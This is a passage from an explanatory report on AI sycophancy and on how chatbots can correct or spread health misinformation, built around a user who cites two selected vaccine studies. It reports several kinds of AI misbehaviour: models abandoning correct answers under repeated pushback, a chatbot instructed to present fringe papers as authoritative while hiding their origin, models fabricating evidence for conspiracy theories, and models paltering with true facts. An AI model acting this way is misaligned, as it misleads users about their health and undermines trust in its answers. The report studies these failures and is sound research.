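Invented sources made models more likely to accept a claim in the first message, but less likely to accept one that challenged an answer they had already given. In their written reasoning, the models examined the sources more closely when they came as a challenge, which may explain the difference. This conflicts with the result from Fanous and colleagues, who also found that models yielded slightly more when the rebuttal came up front. The two teams tested different models and counted different things, so it is hard to say which pattern is more general.

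Ping and colleagues found that the models they tested were more likely to yield when the first message included sources, and the woman pastes her papers in her first message. Closer scrutiny might also protect her less than it protected those models, because it can expose an invented paper, but hers are real. Giving the models the verified answer beforehand cut yielding in the first message from 3.7% to 1.3%, so a model that looks up a good systematic review before replying would probably do better.

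She also states her conclusion, and that alone can influence a model. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) found that six models adapted their answers to how a prompt framed an issue, even on factual topics such as gravity and DNA. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes how a model that does disagree may do so too ambiguously for the user to notice.

### Pressure over many messages

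A worried person may return to the same point several times. Pulipaka and colleagues had a simulated user send five messages to each of eight models from 2026, adapting the pressure to the replies. The share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. On average, the models abandoned a well-supported position in about a third of conversations without being given a new reason. Of the failures that the scoring model quoted, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them.

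The researchers designed these conversations to be difficult, and about two-thirds of the failures were mild, so the rates probably overstate what an ordinary user would encounter. The behaviour is fairly easy to change. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate to 3%, though it also made the models colder.

Repetition alone led some older models to affirm false statements. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of Arizona in which researchers repeated each of 100 false statements up to 50 times in one conversation. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of them at first, but affirmed 18 by the fiftieth repetition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly ever switched to affirming a false statement. According to Kelley's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, the university's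 account, all seven models were more susceptible on obscure topics, which might include a new vaccine.

When the Arizona researchers showed the seven models their own false answers in a fresh conversation, four corrected all of their errors. The number of errors was small, but someone who has argued with a chatbot for an hour may get a better answer by starting a new conversation.

### Models that resist users who are right

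A model can also defer too little to cited evidence. If the woman has a heart condition and one of her papers is a good new trial showing that V does cause strokes in people with that condition, the model should change its answer.

The 2026 models seem able to update on valid evidence when it is clear. Pulipaka and colleagues included about 55 conversations in which the user brought valid new evidence, and all eight models updated every time, even when the researchers instructed them to put accuracy first. But a message that proves the user's point is much easier to assess than a clinical paper, so the result doesn't show that models would recognize an important new study.

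Smaller models do worse. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them that the answer didn't seem right, without giving a reason. If a is the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the model then corrects, and k the share of right answers that it abandons, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

One model, Qwen3-4B, got 660 of 1,000 questions right at first. After the challenge, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers (about 147) and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones (about 90), for a net gain of 57. At those rates, a challenge improves accuracy only if the model starts out right less than 76% of the time (43.2 / (43.2 + 13.6)). When models nearly always get a question right, there are few mistakes to correct, so even a slight tendency to abandon right answers can lower overall accuracy.

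Qwen3-4B also needed to reason at length to benefit from being challenged. When Lee limited its reply to a few sentences, it corrected only 12% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy no longer improved. In a version of the test where the model answered without reasoning first, Lee altered its internal activity to make it hold its position. The model then never abandoned a right answer, but its rate of correcting wrong ones fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. A benchmark that counted only abandoned right answers would have scored this as a complete success. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* avoids this problem by also measuring whether models accept correct suggestions.

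Models can also accept false claims and resist factual correction in the same conversation. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a study in which models invented details about scenes that don't exist in the films or novels they were asked about. A follow-up nudge raised agreement with the false claim by 28 percent. In QOSHE's *You can persuade AI models to accept falsehoods as truth, study shows* (2026), a researcher on the project explains that models sometimes did not retract their inventions when users challenged them with facts.

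### Near tests with selected papers

An exact test would give a model two real, peer-reviewed papers whose results differ from the rest of the literature, and have a user ask the model to agree with those results. No published experiment seems to have done this. Fanous and colleagues and Ping and colleagues used invented citations, and *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) used medical evidence that its researchers had altered.

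In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), physicists on the team chose ten real papers on each of two topics from viXra, a repository for physics outside the mainstream. They loaded each set into a custom chatbot built on GPT-5.1. They told the chatbot to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to reveal where they came from.

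In one question, the researchers asked whether the fine-structure constant, a number that matters in atomic physics and that no accepted theory predicts, can be expressed using another number that describes crystals. Ordinary ChatGPT replied that there is no known relationship, and two experts scored this answer 7 and 8 out of 10. The custom chatbot said yes and cited an "exact" formula, and both experts scored its answer 0. Its answers to most of the other questions scored 2 or less, though they were fluent enough that a non-specialist would probably have believed them.

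So ten papers can replace the mainstream view in a chatbot's answers if someone instructs it to rely on them. The woman gives no such instruction, and she sends peer-reviewed papers, which a model might give more weight than viXra papers. The experiment is more like an advocate's website with its own chatbot, where visitors can't see how the owner set up the chatbot.

### How a truthful chatbot can mislead an ideal reasoner

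If a chatbot never states anything false, it might seem that a careful user should eventually reach the truth. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model in which this can fail. Their own example is a user who wonders whether vaccines are safe. In the model vaccines are safe, but the user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

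1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to her belief. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that worry 30% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Because vaccines are safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring and a 2/5 chance of being alarming. If they were dangerous, the chances would be the other way round.
3. The chatbot tells her one of the facts. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a truthful but sycophantic one picks a fact that supports the opinion she just voiced, if it has one.
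4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot picked at random.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened more often with sycophantic chatbots that said only true things, and the increase was significant even when only 10% of the replies were sycophantic.

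The reason is a feedback loop. Each alarming fact multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by (3/5) / (2/5), or 1.5, and each reassuring fact divides them by 1.5. To become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has to hear 12 more alarming facts than reassuring ones. An impartial chatbot gives her an alarming fact 40% of the time, whatever she says, so she is very unlikely to become that sure.

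A fully sycophantic chatbot responds to what she says. When she voices worry, it can offer an alarming fact unless both of its facts are reassuring, so she hears one with probability 1 − 0.6², or 64%. When she voices confidence, she hears an alarming fact only if both are alarming, which has probability 0.4², or 16%. If p is her current belief that vaccines are dangerous, the overall chance that the next fact is alarming is

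0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

When p is 50%, 40% of the facts she hears are alarming, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But when p is above about 71%, she hears more alarming facts than reassuring ones, and each alarming fact makes her more likely to voice worry again. Three alarming facts in a row at the start are enough to take her past 71%. By this arithmetic, she has about a 15% chance of becoming 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds, compared with less than 1% if the chatbot is impartial.

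The first simulated user reasons perfectly from the facts she is given but is wrong about how the chatbot picks them. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated a user who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks facts and estimates from its replies how often it is being sycophantic. This second user was much less likely to be misled, but her risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when at least 20% of replies were sycophantic. A sycophantic chatbot that used only true facts misled her more often than one that made things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect statistically.

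This user's chance of becoming 99% sure of the falsehood can't exceed about 1%, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. That could still affect many people if a billion use chatbots. But the larger danger is to users who, like many of Enke's participants, never suspect that the evidence was selected.

The model leaves out most of what could help the woman with vaccine V. The simulated user can't ask a doctor or look anything up. Every fact carries the same weight, so no systematic review can settle the question, and the chatbot never says where the evidence as a whole points. The conversation also runs for 100 rounds, which few people would spend on one vaccine. On the other hand, real users often start out worried rather than undecided, and they don't update by Bayes' rule.

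The size of the danger also depends on how often chatbots choose true facts to please their users, which nobody seems to have measured. If a truthful chatbot is sycophantic in fewer than about 42% of its replies, even a user who is certain that vaccines are dangerous will hear more reassuring facts than alarming ones. Chandra and colleagues roughly estimate the rate of sycophancy at 50 to 70%, but they base this on the results of Fanous and colleagues, which are mostly corrections of wrong answers.

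### What agreement does to confidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested a similar idea on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, with a chatbot supplying further examples. Someone who guesses that the numbers go up by two will think 8-10-12 confirms it. But 8-10-12 also fits the real rule, that all three numbers are even. An example like 2-8-14 would expose the mistake.

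When the chatbot gave random examples that fit the rule, 29.5% of people discovered it. With ordinary GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, about the same as the 8.4% with a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses, and these two chatbots inflated people's confidence by similar amounts. GPT-5.1 may have been continuing the obvious pattern rather than favouring the user's guess. People did no worse with a version instructed to praise their thinking (11.8%) than with the ordinary one, so the choice of examples probably mattered more than flattery.

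Rathje and colleagues studied political attitudes in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). As Batista and Griffiths summarize it, people became more extreme and more certain after brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots, and rated themselves as more intelligent. They also rated the sycophantic replies as better. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) similarly reports that sycophantic replies about personal conflicts left people more convinced they were right and less willing to make up.

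Those results come from chatbots that researchers had made more agreeable than usual. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in the study by Rathje and colleagues. In their own experiment, 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investing and giving money away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and then some talked to a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected this to push people with opposite leanings further apart.

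The ordinary chatbot brought people's decisions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Even a version instructed to be more sycophantic didn't push people apart, compared with people who had no chatbot, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable. People who used the ordinary chatbot became more confident in their decisions, but they also became somewhat more accurate on tasks with a right answer, so part of that confidence was justified.

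These participants had only a leaning, while the woman has two published papers and a reason to be afraid, so an agreeable chatbot might do her more harm. But they changed their decisions more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. Even a flattering reply could help her if it told her about the larger studies, though she would notice them more easily in a plainer reply.

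## What correction does to beliefs

If a model tells the woman that her conclusion about vaccine V is wrong, she may not believe it. Psychologists have tested corrections for decades, at first with short written statements and more recently with chatbots. Both usually make people less sure of a false belief, though many still hold it. People who come to view a vaccine more favorably also don't necessarily get it.

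### Corrections written by people

Since the 1980s, psychologists have run versions of an experiment about a warehouse fire. Participants read a series of bulletins, one of which reports that a closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. A later bulletin retracts this and says the closet was empty. Most people remember the retraction, but when a researcher asks them why there was so much smoke, many still mention the paint. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

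*Debunking health myths on the internet* describes the best-supported explanation: people build a simple causal story, and a correction leaves a gap in it. Many people prefer a complete but wrong story to a correct one with a gap. In the fire experiments, the paint had less influence when the retraction also named another cause, such as arson. If a model tells the woman only that V didn't cause the 300 deaths, she still has to explain them. Learning how many deaths to expect in an ordinary week leaves her with less to explain.

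Researchers often measure a correction's effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In 2017, Man-pui Sally Chan, Dolores Albarracín and two colleagues pooled laboratory experiments and found that corrections had a large effect (1.14 to 1.33), but that the misinformation still had a large influence afterwards (0.75 to 1.06). In a 2020 meta-analysis, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky also found that some influence remained, but estimated it at only about 0.1.

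Laboratory studies of corrections often use invented events, such as one at an imaginary warehouse, that people have no strong feelings about. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites research suggesting that corrections may lose 60% of their effect when the misinformation comes from the real world. Still, they do work outside the laboratory. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, cites a study in which fact-checks were effective in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

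### The backfire effect

For years, many people who worked on misinformation worried that corrections could strengthen false beliefs. In a 2010 paper, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had students read a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some versions included a correction, and conservatives who read it became more likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. This "backfire effect" became a common argument against correcting people at all.

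The idea that corrections backfire has not held up well. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that reliably backfired. Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2015 that telling people the flu vaccine can't give them flu made them less likely to believe it could, but also made those most worried about side effects less willing to get the shot. When Kathryn Haglin repeated the experiment, she found no such drop in willingness.

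A correction might also backfire by introducing people to a false claim they had never heard, which could later seem true because it is familiar. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, tested this in three experiments and found no backfire immediately or a week later. The one hint of it was among people who were sceptical of the correction, in their open-ended answers but not their ratings. So a small risk may remain with a user who distrusts the source, but fear of backfire is a poor reason for a model to defer to the woman.

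### An average close to zero

In 2023, Chan and Albarracín published a meta-analysis on misinformation about science, such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines contained microchips. Across 205 effects from 60,861 people, the average effect of a correction was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.43. They concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were, on average, unsuccessful.

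That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. Suppose people's answers on a 100-point scale typically differ by 25 points. An effect of 0.19 would then be a shift of about 5 points, and the interval would run from 1.5 points in the wrong direction to almost 11 in the right one. That range is consistent both with corrections doing nothing and with their being quite useful.

*Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025), part of a series about averages of this kind, discusses the paper's "dire conclusion." An average over very different studies may not describe any of them. If half of all corrections had an effect of 0.4 and the other half had none, the average would be 0.2, which wouldn't help anyone choose between corrections. Chan and Albarracín did find that corrections worked less well for health than for other subjects, and better when they were detailed, when people probably knew both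 sides already, and when the issue wasn't politically polarized.

Detail seems to matter for conspiracy theories as well. Lukasz Stasielowicz pooled 273 effects from 27,996 people in *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*. According to PsyPost's *data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, examining the dates and numbers in a particular theory worked better than encouraging general scepticism, and offering another explanation of the events also helped. Few people know enough to do this for every theory, which is one reason researchers tried AI.

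### Debunking by chatbot

In a debunking dialogue, an AI answers a person's own reasons for a doubtful belief with counterevidence. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024) reports the best-known test of this. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The AI then argued against the theory for three rounds or, in the control group, chatted about something unrelated. Afterward, the participant rated the statement again.

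The dialogues reduced belief by about 20% on average, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and the effect was still present two months later. But a 20% reduction takes someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so the typical participant still thought the theory was more likely true than false. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims made by the AI as true and the other as misleading.

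In June 2026, *Science* issued an editorial expression of concern about the paper. Such a notice warns readers of possible problems while the journal investigates, and is not a retraction. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the screening rules described in the paper differed from those used in the analysis, and that a code-merging error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers told *Science* that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Nyhan and his students had reproduced the findings in two independent experiments.

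The researchers released corrected data on 29 September. The samples are now 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, down from 774 and 1,416. Of these, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The main result is still a reduction in belief of about 20%. The corrected analysis of whether people intended to join protests uses only the second of the two survey waves in the second experiment. A user could truthfully tell a chatbot that *Science* has flagged this paper, and the chatbot would need these details to explain how much the flag matters.

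### Which parts of the dialogue matter

Participants might have changed their minds because they thought a machine was neutral, or because it was patient with them, or because it wore them down. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested such explanations by changing one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 US adults who believed a conspiracy theory. The first experiment used GPT-4 and had these results:

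| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard dialogue) | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to be brief, which halved its replies | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Left people's own evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
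| Had people rate their belief before they elaborated on their evidence | 10.3 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly worse than the standard dialogue. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied much more on stories and somewhat more on appeals to empathy. Of the people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% after the standard dialogue. Telling people they were wrong therefore did little without evidence, and evidence worked about as well when the AI wasn't trying to persuade anyone. This is encouraging for contextualizing, which also relies on evidence.

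Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found something similar with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. An AI that addressed each person's own claim reduced their confidence in it more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect did. Tailoring the arguments to the person's values made no significant difference.

The second experiment in *Just the Facts* used GPT-5.2 to test whether a conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's reasons, and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated subject such as cats and dogs. The researchers estimate that the single message kept 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. So even if the woman reads only one reply, it could still make a difference.

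The comparisons in the table are less precise than they look. Each could reliably detect a loss only if it was at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. For instance, warning people that the AI would try to change their minds might have reduced the effect by anywhere from zero to about 6 points.

The statement that people rated often included the evidence they had cited, so they could have lowered their rating because that evidence looked weak and still believed the theory. Two rows address this possibility. When the researchers left the evidence out of the statement, belief fell by at least as much. The possibility matters for the woman, who might concede that her two papers prove little and still think that V causes strokes.

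People who trusted AI more also changed their minds more. Even among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the dialogue reduced belief by 10.7 points relative to the control group. The dialogue had a smaller effect on people who thought the counterarguments they had already heard were weak.

These dialogues seem far more powerful than the corrections that Chan and Albarracín pooled, with a Cohen's d of 0.88 in the second experiment against 0.19. Part of the gap arises because d divides the effect by the spread of people's answers. The researchers kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher, so the starting answers had a standard deviation of only about 15 points. If it had been 25 points, the same 13-point effect would have given a d of about 0.5.

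### When few facts are available

If V is new, a model may have little evidence to offer. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested dialogues about events that had just happened. One experiment ran 3 to 11 days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and another ran 6 to 8 days after a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People who suspected a conspiracy discussed it with an AI, read a fixed list of the known facts, or talked to the AI about something else.

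In both experiments, belief fell by about 7 points more after the debunking dialogue than after the unrelated chat, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than after the list of facts. In July 2024, the AI, like the public, knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Less of what it said was evidence and reasoning than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It spent more time on how much was still unknown, asked more questions and more often encouraged people to rely on credible sources.

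A model could reasonably tell the woman that researchers don't know much about a new vaccine yet. But it would then also have to tell her that this limits how sure anyone can be that V is safe.

The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the attempt on Trump, police found another gunman on his property. People who'd had the debunking dialogue about the first attempt had roughly half the odds of thinking the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. The dialogue in the Kirk experiment had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later church shooting in Michigan, but general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower a month later.

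### A chatbot against a leaflet

Comparing a chatbot with a bare list of facts is a fairly weak test. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, ran a harder one in a trial with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Their children were old enough for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer, but hadn't had it as far as the parents knew.

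One group of parents saw no message. A second spent at least three minutes reading their government's HPV vaccine material, a page or two of ordinary text. The other two groups spent at least three minutes talking to GPT-4o, which had instructions to encourage vaccination and knew each parent's main reason for hesitating. It gave one of these groups its usual long answers and kept each reply to the other to three sentences or fewer.

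Parents then rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year. These are the effects compared with no message, as Cohen's d:

| | Straight afterwards | 45 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Government material | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot with long answers | 0.48 | No detectable effect |
| Chatbot with short answers | 0.33 | No detectable effect |

None of the three increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated. Forty-five days is a short time to book and attend an appointment, and the trial was too small to detect modest differences. It does show how a weak comparison can mislead, because the chatbots would have looked like a success if they had been compared only with the no-message group. In Scheffler's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, the senior researcher, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, remarks that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't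 really a fair test."

An earlier trial in China had a better outcome. Parents who could use a chatbot for two weeks were substantially more likely to vaccinate their daughters or book an appointment than parents who received nothing. But that trial can't show whether a good leaflet would have been as effective over the same period.

An earlier version of the HPV paper, *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025), also reports on dropouts. In the two chatbot groups, 39 and 33 parents began the session but never gave a final rating, compared with 9 in the leaflet group and 11 in the group with no message. Across the whole trial, parents who dropped out were slightly more hesitant about vaccines at the start. Outside a paid study, parents who don't want to argue with a chatbot can leave even more easily.

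The HPV results may differ from those of the *Science* experiments, in which the effect lasted two months, because the HPV trial measured what parents planned to do, while the experiments measured what people believed. A mother can stop worrying about side effects and still never get around to calling the clinic. The HPV conversations could also be as short as three minutes, and the chatbot had instructions to encourage vaccination whatever the parent said.

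It is harder to explain why a leaflet did about as well as a chatbot here, when a list of facts did worse than a dialogue after the Kirk killing. Perhaps parents' worries about the HPV vaccine are common enough for a leaflet to answer most of them in advance, while a fixed list can't anticipate each person's own theory about an assassination. In that case, the woman might get as much from a good public page about V and stroke, if one exists, as from a chatbot. But a general leaflet about V probably wouldn't mention her two papers.

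### When the AI argues for the false side

If evidence is what persuades people in these dialogues, invented evidence might work too. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that was randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

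In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, which had permission to lie, belief fell by 12.9 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 11.9 when it argued in favour. The difference between these two effects could easily be due to chance. An AI fact-checker with web access judged about 23% of the model's checkable claims in favour of the theories to be false, compared with 4.5% of its claims against them. Participants still rated the arguments in favour as stronger and said they had learned more from them.

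One participant thought it 49% likely that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o gave them fabricated evidence for this, their estimate rose to 99%. The researchers then revealed the deception and had a second AI rebut the false claims, and the estimate fell to 10%. This example is extreme, but participants who had heard arguments for a theory ended up, on average, about 3 points below where they had started after the correction. A chatbot that has misled someone can therefore undo much of the harm, at least if it does so straight away and admits what happened.

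Among the other models told to argue for the conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually did so and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, which lowered belief by 14 points. Newer models have since replaced all four, but GPT-5.2's behavior shows that a capable model doesn't have to comply with such a request.

In that last experiment, participants also drafted a social media post about their theory. Hearing the case against the theory made them much less willing to share a supportive post, while hearing the case for it had little effect on sharing, even where it raised their private belief.

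### Misleading with true statements

In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This barely changed its effect when it argued against conspiracy theories, as belief still fell by 11 points. When it argued for them, belief rose by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction.

The average of 4.6 points overstates how much the instruction weakened misleading arguments. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to support the theory, it didn't, and often it argued against the theory while laying out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which pulled the average down. When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by about 7.6 points, 64% of its effect without the instruction.

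Few of those arguments depended on lies. With the instruction, only 5.9% of the model's claims for the theories were false, and belief still rose by about 5 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations. Without the instruction, belief rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter, almost the same as the overall average. These comparisons are only suggestive because the researchers didn't assign people to more or less accurate conversations, but nothing in them indicates that a misleading argument needs many false statements.

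Paltering is misleading someone with statements that are each true. A model could palter by telling the woman that two peer-reviewed papers link V to stroke, that VAERS has 300 reports of deaths within a week of the shot, and that VAERS misses many events. She could check each statement and find it true, but together they would mislead her because they leave out the other 38 studies and the 3,800 deaths that would have occurred anyway.

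The simulated chatbot misled an ideal reasoner by choosing true facts to match her opinion. A fact-checker who went through its replies claim by claim would miss this, and instructing the model only to be truthful would not prevent it. A developer would also need to check whether the conclusion a reader is likely to draw fits the evidence as a whole.

Reassurance can also mislead people with true statements. In July 1999, a model could have reassured a parent about RotaShield by accurately describing the VAERS reports, while the vaccine was harming infants.

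### From conspiracy theories to real studies

The woman doesn't believe a conspiracy theory, so these results may not apply to her. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) is somewhat closer to her situation. The researchers recruited 506 people who believed a conspiracy theory and 449 who held some other belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. After two rounds of dialogue with GPT-4o, belief fell by 10 points in the first group and 5 in the second. Whether the researchers described the chatbot as an AI or as an expert made no detectable difference.

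*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* is closer in subject because its participants, from the United States and Britain, had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. The chatbots reduced their belief in health conspiracies, apparently despite seeming to be AI. But people who distrust a vaccine don't necessarily have studies to cite.

An AI has less to refute when a user cites real studies. If someone argues that the moon landing was a hoax because the flag seemed to flutter, the AI can explain why it looked that way, and the person loses that reason for the belief. The woman's two papers really do report a link between V and stroke, so the AI can only add what she hasn't seen. This might work less well than refuting a false claim, since she could accept all the other studies and still give more weight to the two that frightened her.

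There are also reasons to expect it to work better. A conspiracy theorist can dismiss contrary evidence as part of the cover-up, but someone who cites peer-reviewed papers has already accepted that such papers count. She would have trouble justifying trust in two of them while rejecting 38 others that used similar methods. If she is like many of Enke's participants, she may not know about the other studies. She may also be less certain than she sounds, in which case the people who started out unsure and moved by about 12 points are a better guide to her response than committed believers.

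The conspiracy experiments also use a measure of success that doesn't suit selective evidence. Nearly all of the theories were false, so the researchers could treat any fall in belief as an improvement. But people who bring real studies are sometimes right, like the parents who worried in 2021 about myocarditis in their teenage sons. A chatbot that lowered belief by 10 points whatever the user cited would do well in most of these experiments and would have misled those parents. To test whether a chatbot helps with selective evidence, researchers would have to include both users whose studies are representative and users whose studies aren't, and check that only the second group becomes less sure.

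## How to supply the missing evidence

To put the woman's two papers in context, an AI has to do several things in a short reply:

- confirm what the papers found
- say how they compare with the other studies of V
- explain why they might differ
- give the risk in absolute numbers
- state a conclusion and how confident it is
- say what evidence would change that conclusion

Researchers have tested most of these parts separately, usually with articles, televised debates or social media posts rather than conversations with an AI. Nobody seems to have tested them all together.

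### Confirming the finding

In a 1999 meta-analysis, Daniel O'Keefe found that messages that raised opposing arguments and answered them were slightly more persuasive than messages that left them out, while messages that raised them without answering them were slightly less persuasive. So an AI that acknowledges the woman's papers and then changes the subject might be less persuasive than one that never mentions them.

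Ignoring her two studies isn't a good option either, because she has already read them. *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation* (Zaske, 2024) describes an experiment with 152 college students who had seen misinformation. Those who then read an article that gave only the correct facts kept more misconceptions than those who read one that named the error and refuted it. A reply that summarized the reassuring studies of V without mentioning her two would resemble the facts-only article.

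The students' misinformation was false, but the AI has to accept the findings in the woman's papers and dispute only what she concludes from them. People who add notes to accurate posts on X face a similar task. *Fact-check?* (2026) sorts such notes by whether the writer concedes that the post's central claim is true, and by whether the writer objects to a fact, to missing context or to what the post implies. A developer could sort an AI's replies the same way.

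AI models seem to have difficulty taking this middle position. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models judged claims against evidence and could answer "supports", "refutes", "not enough information" or "conflicting". The "conflicting" label included claims that are literally true but leave out context that would change the impression they give. The models chose the last two answers too rarely. A model with this habit might tell the woman that her papers are wrong, or that they prove her point.

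### Giving each side its weight

False balance means presenting two positions as equals when the evidence for them is not equal. *A dangerous balancing act* quotes the science journalist Boyce Rensberger, who says balanced coverage means "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence". A sentence that does this is called a weight-of-evidence statement. For V, an example is "38 of the 40 studies found no rise in strokes."

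Megan Imundo and David Rapp tested weight-of-evidence statements in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view made people think experts agreed less, even when the mainstream view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. People who then read one of these statements showed no drop in perceived agreement, and some of their beliefs became more accurate. Northwestern University (2022) reports that emphasizing the consensus also reduced the weight participants gave to climate change deniers.

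According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, in other experiments, seeing both sides made people think experts were divided even when they also learned how much support each side had. A weight-of-evidence statement probably helps, but it may not fully undo that impression.

Simply having more people on one side doesn't seem to help. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 people, mostly university students, a mock TV discussion about a vaccine for an invented disease. The panel had either three supporters and three opponents of vaccination, or five supporters and one opponent. In all three experiments, the opponents reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated by about the same amount with either panel.

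In the third experiment, all the guests spoke, but they divided the same arguments among them, so the larger side had more speakers but no more evidence. This suggests the AI should make clear that the 38 studies are separate investigations, not 38 people repeating one opinion.

Two of the experiments also tested a short warning about false balance, given before the discussion. It reduced the damage to people's intentions, but it explained only about 2 to 4% of the variation in how much those intentions changed, compared with about 8 to 13% for having a supporter answer the opponent's arguments. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, a warning about false balance also protected readers, though information about the scientific consensus worked better.

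### Naming the technique

An AI can respond to selective evidence by presenting the rest of the research or by explaining why selected studies mislead. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) calls these topic rebuttal and technique rebuttal. In six experiments, 1,773 people heard or read a debate in which someone argued against vaccination or action on climate change. Depending on the experimental condition, an advocate for the scientific position corrected the facts, exposed the technique, did both or was absent.

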